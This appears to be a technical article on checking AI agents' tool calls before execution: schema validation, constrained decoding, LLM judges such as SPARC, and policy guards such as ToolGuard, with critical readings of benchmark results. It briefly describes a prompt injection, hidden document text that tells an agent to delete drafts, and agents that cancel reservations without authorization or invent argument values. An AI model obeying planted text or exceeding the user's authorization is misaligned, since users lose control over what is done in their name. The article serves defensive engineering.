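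More expressive schemas also require precautions from whoever runs the validator. A `$ref` can point to a web address, and if the validator fetches such addresses automatically, a malicious tool definition could make it request pages from a company's internal network. McBride and Hungerford therefore forbid automatic fetching and recommend limits on schema depth and validation time.

Software support is uneven. In *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, Hungerford later tested 24 models on six tool schemas, with 20 trials for each combination. Anthropic's interface and OpenAI's older chat-completions interface both rejected a schema with `oneOf` at the top level. Two Qwen models wrote invalid arguments for that schema on every host that accepted it. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 65% of trials when the prompt included a hint about the right structure and in none when it did not. Most combinations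 worked, though, and 115 of 128 comparable results stayed the same with a more natural prompt.

Hungerford also found that neither the TypeScript nor the Python MCP toolkit validates 2020-12 inputs faithfully by default. A developer has to add a suitable validator and should test it with a call that breaks each conditional rule. The check can also use a different schema from the one the model receives. If a provider refuses `oneOf`, the developer can send the model a simpler schema, explain the rule in the description, and keep the full version for the check.

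### The transfer_funds demonstration

*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, Agentic AI Foundation, August 2026) shows what a conditional rule can add. It describes an invented bank with a `transfer_funds` tool, where transfers above $10,000 need an approval code. Caldeira built two versions of the tool with the same code and the same ledger, which refuses illegal transfers. In one version, the rule appears only in the argument descriptions, while in the other it is also in the schema.

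The agent tries to move $12,500 between two internal accounts without the required compliance approval code. In the prose-only version, the call passes the schema and reaches the ledger, which rejects it. The agent receives the words "transfer rejected" and stops. In the strict version, the server rejects the call before it reaches the ledger and lists `compliance_approval_code` as a missing required property. The agent copies the code from the user's prompt and retries, and the transfer succeeds.

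The demonstration is a single staged case. Caldeira withheld the code from the first call because a capable model often includes it without help. The orchestrator, the software running the agent's loop, attempts repairs only after a validation error. The prose-only agent stopped because the orchestrator made it stop, so the demonstration does not test whether a model could have recovered from the vague message. A model would have had a fair chance of recovering, since the prompt contained the code and the tool's description explained when to use it.

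The stricter schema let the agent tell a fixable mistake from a final refusal. It did not make the bank safer, since the ledger blocked the illegal transfer both times. A call with a missing code is worth retrying, up to a limit, but a call refused for "insufficient funds" usually is not. Caldeira recommends separate error types for the two cases.

The schema check also can't show that anybody approved the transfer. The demonstration's schema contains the one valid code, so a model could copy it without asking anyone. Caldeira notes that a real bank would verify the approval on its server.

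### How schemas affect what the model writes

Sigdel and Baral ran a more controlled comparison, though with a very weak model. They gave an agent software-diagnosis tasks involving logs, metrics, configuration files and a small code repository. The agent received the tool descriptions as prose, as JSON Schema, or as JSON Schema with detailed error messages after invalid calls. They generated the prose and the schemas from the same source, so all three versions contained the same rules.

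They ran eight tasks with budgets of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps and three random seeds, using a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Of the 288 runs, they excluded 12 because the model timed out. They report mean counts per run rather than rates. The percentages below are approximate because they divide those counts by seven steps, the average budget.

| Outcome per run | Prose | JSON Schema | JSON Schema with detailed errors |
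|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 (77%) | 3.72 (53%) | 3.72 (53%) |
| Valid calls that could not run | 0.54 (8%) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid but unhelpful calls | 0.93 (13%) | 3.03 (43%) | 3.03 (43%) |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three kinds of failure add up to 6.86 of the seven steps with prose and 6.75 with either schema. If the categories do not overlap, almost every step failed in all three conditions. The schemas mostly turned calls that could not run into calls that ran but achieved nothing. The researchers identified these unhelpful calls by comparing each valid call with a set of acceptable routes to the solution.

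Detailed error messages made no difference to any reported average. Sigdel and Baral also planned to compare a generic message, one that named the faulty field and expected type, and one that added the allowed values and a hint, but they report no results. The study therefore does not show how detailed an error message should be.

These results are weak evidence about stronger agents because the model was so small. It never completed a task, so the experiment couldn't show whether better schemas or error messages would raise the success rate of a model that can complete some. It may also have been unable to use the detailed error messages, which a stronger model might use to correct its call immediately. The three seeds may not have added much evidence because the researchers used deterministic decoding, which normally produces the same output each time.

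A small test with stronger models suggests that they need little help with formats. Fox (2026), in *Do stricter MCP tool schemas increase agent reliability?*, gave an expense-tracking agent 17 requests, such as "Two Mondays ago I spent $8.75 on coffee." Fox defined the date argument in four ways, from a plain string to an exact pattern. GPT-4.1 mini chose the right date for 12 of the 17 requests with every version. All its mistakes were well-formed dates from bad arithmetic, so a schema check would have accepted them. GPT-5.3-Codex got all 17 right with every version.

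Written guidance made more difference when the agent had to choose an expense category. With only a list of allowed categories, GPT-4.1 mini called the tool for 16 of 17 requests and chose the expected category in 13. When Fox added instructions for choosing between categories, the model called the tool for all 17 and chose the expected category in 15, though the specification roughly doubled in length. With so few requests, a difference of two could be chance. Some category choices were also debatable. A spa treatment, for example, could count as health or beauty.

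### Preventing malformed calls during generation

*Constrained decoding* enforces a schema while the model is writing. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and one token is chosen. The decoder gives zero probability to any token that would break the schema and scales up the rest.

Suppose the model is choosing a cabin for the customer who wants the cheapest flight. It assigns a probability of 50% to `basic_economy`, 20% to `economy` and 30% to the forbidden value `cheapest`. For simplicity, treat each value as one token. Constrained decoding removes `cheapest` and divides the other probabilities by 0.7, so `basic_economy` rises to 71% and `economy` to 29%. This makes the right answer, `basic_economy`, more likely, but it also makes `economy` more likely, and a call with that wrong answer will run because the value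 is allowed.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of this result:

```
P(right answer, constrained) = P(right answer) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

Each Z is the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at one step on the way to the right answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the constraint cannot make the right answer less likely. If the model already follows the schema perfectly, every Z equals 1 and the constraint has no effect.

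The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and that the schema permits the right answer. If the airline introduces a new cabin and forgets to add it to the schema's list, constrained decoding makes the correct booking impossible and leaves no error in the log. A schema check would also block the booking, but somebody could find the rejections and fix the list.

The airline example also shows when checking afterwards would work better. Without the constraint, the agent is right 50% of the time, books the wrong cabin 20% of the time, and has its call rejected 30% of the time. If it gets one more attempt after a rejection and chooses correctly with probability *r*, its chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3*r*. This beats the 71% success rate with the constraint only if *r* is above about 71%. A good rejection message may raise *r* that high, but every retry takes another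 model turn.

*XGrammar-2* (2026) introduces a constrained-decoding engine and reports results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. With Llama 3.2 1B, constrained decoding raised the share of schema-valid calls from 22% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 6% to 33%. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of correct calls rose from 46% to 86%. If the two measures cover the same cases, the share of calls that were valid but wrong also rose, from 16% to 67% for the smaller model and from 6% to 14% for the larger one.

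Models that already write valid calls gain nothing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found no change in accuracy on the same benchmark for Llama and Mistral models whose calls all had a valid format. *Brief Is Better* (2026) found that constrained decoding stopped small models from inventing function names, but they could still choose the wrong real function. Without reasoning first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did so in 24.5% of cases and a 7-billion-parameter model in 9.5%.

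Constrained decoding can also affect whether a model calls a tool at all. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), restricting Qwen2.5-7B to a list of tool names raised correct tool selection from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. On another benchmark, the same kind of restriction lowered Qwen2.5-3B's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because it pushed the model to pick a tool when none was suitable.

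When a developer constrains an agent's final answer to JSON, the model may be unable to call tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that the constraint may forbid the tags that open a tool call. A pre-call check would not detect this problem, because there would be no call to inspect.

#### Coverage and answer quality

A constrained-decoding engine may support only part of JSON Schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on thousands of real schemas. The table shows the share of schemas for which each engine produced valid output. Medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields, and hard ones have 100 to 500.

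| Engine | Function-call schemas | Medium schemas | Hard schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | Under 1% supported | Under 1% supported |

OpenAI and Gemini were tested with their own models and the other engines with Llama 3.2 1B, so the results are only roughly comparable. The engines have also changed since January 2025, but the ways they failed are still relevant. OpenAI's engine rejected most hard schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69% of hard schemas but produced valid output for only 28%. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar allowed invalid output in 38 of 45 categories, compared with one for Guidance.

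When a constrained decoding engine ignores a schema rule it doesn't support, nothing in the finished call shows that it did. Developers who use constrained decoding should therefore still run the schema check afterwards, which takes very little time compared with generating the call.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that asking for structured output hurt reasoning and writing in every open-weight model it tested, while recent closed models showed little effect. Most of the damage came from the request in the prompt, and constraining the decoder added little. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. Geng and colleagues also found small gains with Llama 3.1 8B, such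 as a rise from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics problems with the best constrained-decoding engine.

The evidence therefore suggests that the prompt is the main problem, at least for simple formats. In *The Format Tax*, letting the model reason freely before writing the structured part recovered most of the lost accuracy. But these experiments mainly used short answers rather than tool calls with many arguments, and *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) notes that earlier work on how formatting hurts performance explicitly excluded function calling.

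#### Putting known facts into the schema

Nguyen and colleagues got their largest gains, up to 17.4%, by adding facts about the task to the constraint. For example, if a puzzle asked for the last letters of four names, they required an answer of exactly four letters. Similarly, once the airline's agent has looked up the customer's profile, the application could make `credit_card_2210` and `gift_card_4417` the only allowed values for `payment_id`.

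The agent's hook is a good place for this list, because the developer can update the list after the lookup without changing the tool's published specification. The narrower schema would stop `gift_card_1001`, whether the application used constrained decoding or checked the call afterwards. It would still accept `credit_card_2210`, because the customer's choice of the gift card appears only in the conversation.

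## Checking the call against the conversation

A *semantic check* compares a well-formed call with the user's request and the facts the agent has gathered, so it can catch a charge to the wrong card. SPARC, the pre-call component of IBM Research's Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK), uses an *LLM judge*, a language model that assesses another model's output, for most of this checking.

### How SPARC checks a call

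In SPARC, fixed code first runs a schema check on the proposed call. One or more LLM judges then use the conversation and the tool specifications to consider what the call means. The questions below follow the description by Wright and colleagues, with examples from the invented airline:

| Question | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Is this the right tool? | The customer asked only for a price, but the agent is booking a flight |
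| Does each value come from the conversation? | `gift_card_1001` appears in no message or lookup |
| Are the earlier steps done? | The agent is booking before it has looked up the customer's profile |
| Are the units and formats right? | The customer gave a weight in pounds, but the tool expects kilograms |

ALTK also lists redundant calls among SPARC's targets, such as a second booking after the first has succeeded.

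The component's documentation, ALTK's *SPARC*, describes four settings:

| Setting | What it checks |
|---|---|
| `SYNTAX` | The tool specification only, without a language model |
| `FAST_TRACK` | Two general questions for the judge: does the call contain invented values, and does it satisfy the constraints on the agent? |
| `SLOW_TRACK` | More questions for the judge, plus unit conversions |
| `TRANSFORMATIONS_ONLY` | Units and formats |

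ALTK recommends `SYNTAX` for tools with no parameters or simple ones. That is bad advice for `book_flight`, which has simple parameters but can charge the wrong card. The harm a wrong value could do is a better basis for choosing a check than the complexity of the parameters.

When SPARC rejects a call, it returns the issue, the evidence and a suggested correction. For the invented payment method, a simplified result might look like this:

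```json
{
  "decision": "reject",
  "issue": "payment_id does not come from the conversation",
  "evidence": "The profile lists credit_card_2210 and gift_card_4417. The customer asked to pay with a gift card.",
  "suggested_correction": {"payment_id": "gift_card_4417"}
}
```

### What code can test

Like a list of allowed values in the schema, a few lines of code can stop `gift_card_1001` without a language model:

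```
known_ids = payment IDs returned by earlier profile lookups
if call.payment_id not in known_ids:
    reject("payment_id is not in the customer's profile")
```

The code should search only the tool results. The model may have written an invented identifier in one of its own earlier messages, and a search of the whole conversation would find it there. The code should also compare complete values, because a partial match would find `gift_card_44` inside `gift_card_4417`.

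This kind of test also applies to many errors by coding agents. *StateMirror* (2026) classified 9,595 tool calls that rested on false assumptions. More than 85% of the assumptions were about the file system or the names available in a Python program, which code can check. Agents that recovered typically used three steps and 22,400 tokens before making a better-founded attempt. In 30.3% of cases, the agent never tried again.

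Some arguments have no source in the conversation. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) separates values that an agent should derive from the context, such as an email's recipient, from text that it should compose, such as the body. The paper's system, ProvenanceGuard, traces only the derived values and accepts those calculated from the context as well as those copied from it. For example, a payment of $1,700 can come from a message that mentions two months' rent at $850 a month.

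ALTK's example of a bad call shows why text written by the agent still needs a judge. A user asks for an email to `team@company.com` about a meeting. The agent addresses it to `teams@company.com` and writes that the meeting is tomorrow, which the user never said. Code can catch the extra letter, but catching the invented date requires understanding the message.

| Question about the booking | Code | LLM judge |
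|---|---|---|
| Did the payment ID appear in a lookup? | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Is that payment method a gift card? | Yes, if the profile records the type | Unnecessary |
| Did the customer ask for a gift card? | Only if the application recorded the choice in a form | Yes |
| Has the agent looked up the profile? | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Did the customer want to book, or only to compare prices? | Rarely | Yes |

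### Converting units and formats

A tracing test that ignores units can make mistakes in both directions. Suppose the airline adds a bag check-in tool that takes the weight in kilograms, and a customer says the bag weighs 50 pounds. A call with a weight of 50 passes the schema, and the test wrongly accepts it because 50 appears in the customer's message. The test would reject the correct value, about 22.7, because it appears nowhere in the conversation.

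SPARC handles such cases by having a language model generate conversion code. This suits the problem because interpreting "50 pounds" requires understanding language, while the multiplication must be exact. Other conversions need outside information. Converting a price from euros requires an exchange rate, and "11/12" could mean November 12 or December 11, so the agent may have to ask the user.

Simpler repairs need no model. Elhadad's *SPARC Static Validator Plugin* describes a code-only version for the ContextForge gateway that can turn the text `"30"` into the number 30 or put a single email address into a list. By default, it only suggests these changes. The plugin validates against Draft 7, an older version of JSON Schema that lacks `dependentRequired` and `unevaluatedProperties`, so it may silently ignore rules that use them. If the ALTK library is missing, the plugin logs a warning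 and lets every call through.

### Correct values that judges reject

A judge can reject a good value because it can't see where the value came from. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied this with seven judges, which scored arguments one at a time. They sorted correct values by origin:

| Origin of the correct value | Airline example |
|---|---|
| Visible in the conversation that the judge receives | `gift_card_4417`, from the profile lookup |
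| Only in a part of the history that software cut | The same ID, after the application shortened the lookup |
| The same information in another format | `2026-12-11`, from "December 11, 2026" |
| A default in the tool specification | One passenger, when the customer gave no number |
| No matching text, so the agent had to infer it | `ORD`, from "Chicago" |

The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values in a given test. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with long tool results, the judges accepted correct values from the part of the history that had been cut 56 to 81 percentage points less often than visible ones. Even on a benchmark where the judges saw everything, they accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than visible values, although the specification they were given stated the default.

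In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues moved the correct value past the point where the software cut the text, and left a wrong value in view. They measured AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one; guessing gives 50%. Hiding the correct value lowered the four judges' AUROC from 92–100% to 40–49%. Three of the judges also received the full history, and all three recovered to at least 98%.

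An application that shortens old tool results to save money should therefore keep the profile lookup intact for the judge. Otherwise the judge may reject `gift_card_4417` and lead the agent to abandon a correct booking. More history helps less with inferred values. On ComplexFuncBench, the full history did not improve AUROC for any of the three judges on values with no matching text, and it lowered AUROC on those values by 14 points for Qwen3-8B.

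Showing the judge only the passages that contain the proposed value is risky, because a wrong value can also appear in the history. When Ma and colleagues tried this with 59 wrong values, three of the four judges each accepted 28 to 49 of them, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted two.

Researchers also disagree about which values count as invented. Ma and colleagues treat an applicable default as correct. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) count a value as a hallucination if the user never supplied it, explicitly or implicitly, even if the guess is right. In their example, a user says only "I want to fly to Sydney," so an agent that fills in a departure city and a date has invented both. A builder probably has to settle this separately for each argument, because assuming one passenger is usually harmless but assuming a payment method is not.

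### Requests with more than one reading

A call can rest on a guess even when every value in it has a source. If the customer said "a gift card" and their profile contained two, the agent could trace either one to the profile but would not know which to use, so it should ask.

ProvenanceGuard checks the call against the conversation in a separate stage. It first asks a language model whether the tool suits the current step, then whether the derived values have sources, and finally whether the context supports more than one reasonable action. The last prompt leaves out the proposed call so that the model doesn't simply find reasons to approve it. The system checks only calls to tools that can change something, to avoid interfering with the agent unnecessarily.

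She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a plain LLM judge, using 11 models for each. On 148 faulty runs from Agent-SafetyBench, where agents acted without information they needed, the plain judge missed 44.3% on average. A single prompt that asked about sources reduced this to 14.7%, and splitting the check into separate stages reduced it to 2.1%. On 62 faulty runs from WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the miss rate fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. The share of successful WorkBench runs that the check interrupted also fell, from 31.2% to 13.0%.

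The results for Agent-SafetyBench include only 34 correct runs, so they give little evidence about false rejections there. ProvenanceGuard also requires the agent's plan, which neither benchmark had recorded. The researchers had GPT-5 infer the plan after showing it the proposed call, which may have made some wrong tools look reasonable.

### SPARC's detection results

ALTK tested SPARC on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and on a set of 1,500 requests, each paired with one correct and one wrong call. *Precision* is the share of a detector's positive verdicts that are right, and *recall* is the share of actual positives it finds.

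| Test | Setting and judge | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | `SLOW_TRACK`, Llama 3.3 70B | Precision 0.823, recall 0.765, accuracy 0.872 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | `SLOW_TRACK`, Phi-4 | Precision 0.944, recall 0.905, accuracy 0.866 |
| 1,500 pairs | `FAST_TRACK`, Llama 4 Maverick | True-positive rate 84.33%, true-negative rate 91.87%, accuracy 88.10% |

The tests used different data and different judges, so they don't show how much the slow setting adds to the fast one.

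ALTK doesn't define "positive," which could mean either a faulty call or a correct one. For BFCL, the published figures settle the question, because together they determine what share of the calls were positive:

```
positive share = (1 - accuracy) / (1 - 2 × recall + recall / precision)

single-turn: 0.128 / 0.400 = 32%
multi-turn:  0.134 / 0.149 = 90%
```

"Positive" almost certainly means faulty. Positives make up 32% of the single-turn calls and 90% of the multi-turn calls written by Granite Function Calling 20B, the model under test. Multi-turn calls are harder, so these figures are far more plausible as rates of faulty calls than as rates of correct ones.

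This makes the multi-turn result much less impressive than its precision suggests. SPARC caught 90.5% of the faulty calls, but the same arithmetic implies that it blocked about half of the correct ones. Precision stayed high because there were so few correct calls to block. A check that rejected everything would have been about 90% accurate, better than SPARC's 86.6%. The single-turn result is more useful, because there SPARC caught 76.5% of the faulty calls and blocked about 8% of the correct ones.

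The meaning of "positive" is less certain for the 1,500 pairs. If ALTK used it for wrong calls, as it did for BFCL, SPARC caught 84.33% of wrong calls and blocked 8.13% of correct ones. If positive meant correct, which would be natural in a comparison with models that score good answers highly, SPARC caught 91.87% of wrong calls and blocked 15.67% of correct ones. The reported accuracy doesn't show which reading is right, because the set has equal numbers of correct and wrong calls and both readings therefore give the same accuracy.

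The same table has an error in the row for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, another model in the comparison. Its two rates, 37.33% and 20.60%, average 28.97%, but the stated accuracy is 54.27%. In the other rows, the stated accuracy matches the average of the two rates. At least one of Granite-Guardian's three numbers must be wrong, so the row isn't reliable evidence that SPARC is better.

SPARC took 2.5 seconds per call, compared with 12 to 50 milliseconds for the scoring models. An agent that makes 20 calls would wait 50 seconds if SPARC checked them all in turn. If only three of those calls changed state, checking just those three would take 7.5 seconds.

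#### How hard the wrong calls were

ALTK's description of the pairs matches FC-RewardBench, which Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues built from BFCL in *ToolRM* (2025). They collected wrong calls from 25 models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Of the 1,500 errors, 650 were wrong argument values and 403 were wrong function names. A schema check could have found at least 124 of the others, such as missing required arguments and wrong types. All the requests are single-turn and have no earlier tool calls, so the benchmark can't test whether SPARC would trace `gift_card_4417` to a profile lookup.

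Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, considered these wrong calls too easy for strong judges, so they built a harder set with multi-turn tasks and mistakes by stronger models. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tested, picked the better call in 64% of all pairs and 41% of the multi-turn pairs. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, every general-purpose judge exceeded 80%. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, because Li and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and required the right choice both times.

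### How many rejections are deserved

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 100 are wrong. If "positive" meant a faulty call in the paired test, SPARC would stop 84 wrong calls and 73 correct ones, so about 54% of the calls it stopped would be wrong. If "positive" meant a correct call, SPARC would stop 92 wrong calls and 141 correct ones, and only 39% of the calls it stopped would be wrong.

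The deserved share falls quickly as the agent improves:

| Wrong calls per 1,000 | Deserved rejections if positive means faulty | Deserved rejections if positive means correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 39% |
| 50 | 35% | 24% |
| 20 | 17% | 11% |
| 10 | 9% | 6% |

Even these figures may be too favorable for a strong agent. They are based on the assumption that SPARC catches the same share of errors however good the agent is, but the mistakes that remain in a good agent's calls are likely to be harder to spot.

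Vijayvargiya and Lokesh saw a related effect when they moved their detector to unfamiliar tools. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.870 to 0.670. They attribute part of the fall to invented arguments being rarer, at 20.7% of calls instead of 35.0%.

A checker can be acceptable even if most of the calls it rejects are correct. If ten in every 1,000 calls are wrong, SPARC would stop about eight wrong calls and 80 correct ones, on the more likely reading. An airline might accept 80 unnecessary retries to prevent eight wrong charges, provided that the agent doesn't replace its correct calls with wrong ones. Retrying 80 correct searches to prevent eight wrong ones would be a waste of time.

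The alternative is to reject less often. If ten calls in 1,000 are wrong, a check that catches 84% of them must block fewer than 0.9% of correct calls for at least half its rejections to be right. A limit this strict can make a check miss many wrong calls. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh allowed false alarms on only 1% of calls without invented arguments, a fine-tuned LLM judge caught 28.3% of the calls that had them.

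A developer can make this adjustment only if the judge returns a score, and SPARC returns a decision instead. Each judge that returns scores also needs its own threshold. In Ma and colleagues' tests on ComplexFuncBench, accepting 80% of correct values required a threshold of 0.002 for Qwen3-8B and 0.631 for CLM, a dedicated scoring model.

### Whether a model can judge its own calls

An agent that takes "Friday" to mean December 18 may make the same mistake when it checks the call. Using the same model as the judge could then add delay and a false sense of security. *TwinCheck* (Dai and Huang, 2026) cites earlier research that found models revising their reasoning without outside evidence could leave it unchanged or make it worse.

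Checking a call can be easier than writing it. To confirm `gift_card_4417`, a judge only has to find it in the profile and see that it is a gift card. Checking the date is no easier than writing it, because the judge has to repeat the agent's calculation.

Results from She and colleagues give the reply some support. GPT-5 produced the Agent-SafetyBench runs, yet all 11 models, including much cheaper ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, missed fewer than 5% of the faulty runs when they followed ProvenanceGuard's stages. But the benchmark cases mostly involved missing information, which the staged questions were designed to detect.

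Dai and Huang's own system used GPT-5.6 Sol as both the agent and the judge. Fixed code looked for suspicious calls, such as one that undid an earlier step without being asked to. The system then proposed a replacement, and the judge compared it with the original. On 159 multi-turn BFCL tasks, success rose from 45.3% to 58.5%. The gain came from the fixed code, not the judge, which accepted all 71 replacements in the main test and a later extension. In all 37 tasks that the system rescued, the repair removed an unrequested reversal of a vehicle control.

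A judge can also be given better evidence. Ma and colleagues had a separate model read the full history without seeing the proposed call and write down the expected value of each argument, with its source. The judge then used this note as a reference. The table shows results on ComplexFuncBench when Qwen3.8-27B served as the judge and also wrote the notes:

| What the judge received | AUROC |
|---|---|
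| A shortened history | 78.9% |
| The shortened history and a note based on that same history | 81.8% |
| The full history | 85.5% |
| The shortened history and a note based on the full history | 95.1% |

The same model did much better when it first worked out the expected value from complete information. Extended reasoning accounted for some of the improvement. Without it, the notes based on the full history gave an AUROC of 88.2%. Notes from a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, also helped the larger judge, raising its AUROC to 88.6%.

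The experiment only partly answers the objection, because the wrong calls came from a pool of 30 models and Qwen3.8-27B was not checking its own mistakes. The notes could even make shared mistakes harder to catch. When Ma and colleagues changed the notes to name a wrong value, the judges accepted it 20 to 58 percentage points more often on two of the three benchmarks. If the note-writer also took Friday to be December 18, the judge would have a written reason to approve the wrong date.

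Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a small add-on to read the agent model's internal activity as it wrote a call. With Qwen3-4B as the agent and false alarms held to 1%, the add-on caught 38.7% of calls with invented arguments, 10 percentage points more than the separate judge. The model's internal state apparently contains signs of uncertainty that the finished call does not. The add-on works only if that internal state reflects that something is missing. When a user said "2 PM" and the tool needed a full date and time, the agent sometimes invented the date and the add-on missed it. The add-on also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

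The simplest way to help a weak agent is to have a stronger model check its calls. ALTK reports that GPT-4o Mini benefits more from GPT-4o's checks than from its own, but gives no figures for the self-checks. An airline that already uses one of the strongest models has fewer stronger models to choose from. It can instead have code calculate Friday's date and look up the payment ID, then ask a model from another developer whether the customer wanted to pay with the gift card.

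## Checking whether the call is permitted

The gift-card booking for Friday's flight passes the schema check and the semantic check, but the airline doesn't accept gift cards within seven days of departure. To stop the call, the middleware needs a *rule check*, which tests whether the agent is allowed to make it.

A call is permitted only if the organization's rules allow it and the user authorized it. In the gift-card booking, the user authorized the call but the rules don't allow it. If a customer says "find me something cheaper" and the agent cancels the existing reservation to make room for a new one, the cancellation may follow the rules and serve the customer's goal, but the customer didn't authorize it.

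A list of permitted tools is not enough for either test. In an example from *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent is allowed to use a transfer tool but proposes an amount above the policy limit. Many developers put the whole policy in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "best-effort" strategy and proposes turning the policy into code instead.

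### Rules compiled into code

The airline's seven-day rule takes only a few lines:

```
def gift_card_rule(call, profile, today):
    card = profile.payment_methods[call.payment_id]
    days_left = (call.date - today).days
    if card.type == "gift_card" and days_left <= 7:
        deny("Gift cards cannot pay for flights within seven days")
```

Friday is three days away, so the code blocks the booking. A company with a long policy document may need dozens of such functions, and ToolGuard, the system that Zwerdling and colleagues built at IBM, uses language models to write them. It does most of the work before the agent goes into service:

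1. A model reads the policy and the tool specifications, then lists the rules that apply to each tool, with the supporting passages.
2. It splits compound rules into separate ones and sets aside any that nobody could test before the call.
3. It writes examples of requests that obey and break each rule. A person can correct the rules and examples at this point.
4. A model turns the examples into tests, writes a function for each rule and revises it until the tests pass or the attempts run out.

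When the agent later proposes a call, the guard for that tool receives the arguments and the conversation. It can also use read-only tools, for example to look up how many seats are left. The call runs only if every rule's function accepts it. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation of the broken rule.

Wright and colleagues list ToolGuard in IBM's toolkit as "deterministic policy enforcement." This description applies to the finished code, which gives the same verdict on the same data. The process that writes the code is not deterministic, and ToolGuard's documentation, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, tells developers to have a person review the results.

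Zwerdling and colleagues worked out by hand which parts of the τ-bench airline policy applied to each of the 14 airline tools. With GPT-4o, 88% of the passages that ToolGuard selected were relevant, but it found only 77% of the relevant passages. A missing rule is harder for a reviewer to notice than an unnecessary one. Adding an unrelated retail policy to the document lowered the combined score for precision and recall from 0.80 to 0.65, which suggests that ToolGuard may also do worse on companies' long policy manuals.

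The researchers then ran the generated guards on 61 tests they had written themselves. GPT-4.1's guards passed 82% on average when generated from the handmade list of rules and 75% when generated from the automatic one. For at least one tool, they passed only 54%. ToolGuard's own tests cannot reveal a misunderstanding of the policy, because the tests and the code are based on the same reading of it. Newer models would probably do better, but a developer should still write some tests independently.

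The guards did help the agent. Zwerdling and colleagues used the 22 airline tasks in which the customer's request breaks a rule and ran each task ten times:

| Method | Tasks completed correctly in all ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 5 of 22 |
| Policy repeated before each action | 6 of 22 |
| ToolGuard, fully automatic | 11 of 22 |

ToolGuard raised the average success rate on a single attempt from 45.0% to 68.5%. Repeating the policy helped little, perhaps because it only prompted the agent to reconsider and did not block any calls.

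These tasks favor a strict guard because the agent should refuse at least part of each request. The experiment left out the other 28 airline tasks, where blocking a permitted call could turn a success into a failure. This is a real risk because the generated guards failed more often on tests of permitted calls than on tests of forbidden ones. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to faulty code that stopped the guards from finishing.

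### Rules in plain language

The rules in Google's semantic governance policies stay in plain English, and an LLM judge applies them to each call. Google released the policies as a preview, which Pogorelec described in November 2026 in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*.

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a gateway that intercepts the model's reply before it reaches the agent. The gateway sends the proposed call to a policy engine, along with the user's prompt, the conversation, the list of tools and the rules. The engine tests whether the call matches what the user wanted and whether it complies with the rules. If the call fails either test, the engine replaces it with a denial and a reason. The test of user intent is on by default and works even if nobody has written any rules.

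Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses before the earnings release, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority." Pogorelec describes three cases:

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the company's controller | Allowed | The call passes both tests |
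| Email an outside investor and copy a personal Gmail address | Denied | It breaks the rule about unreleased results |
| Delete drafts, after hidden text in a document told the agent to do so | Denied | The user did not ask for it |

The judge can apply the earnings rule only if it is given the date of the release. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, advises putting such facts in the agent's instructions. For the airline, these facts would include today's date. Google's engine does not check replies that a model streams piece by piece.

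Sehrawat warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and recommends starting with a dry run, in which the judge records its verdicts without enforcing them. The airline could do this for a few weeks of bookings and have staff read the denials, along with a sample of the approvals, since any errors the judge missed would be among the approvals. Google's overview gives no error rates, so a customer's own dry run may be the best evidence available.

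### Choosing between code and a judge

| | Code | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rule | Somebody has to choose one reading in advance | The judge may choose a different reading for each call |
| Same call and same data | Same verdict | The verdict may vary |
| Unexpected wording from a user | Often fails | Usually copes |
| Change to a rule | Edit or regenerate the code, then test it | Edit the text, then repeat the dry run |
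| Delay | Usually milliseconds | Another model call |

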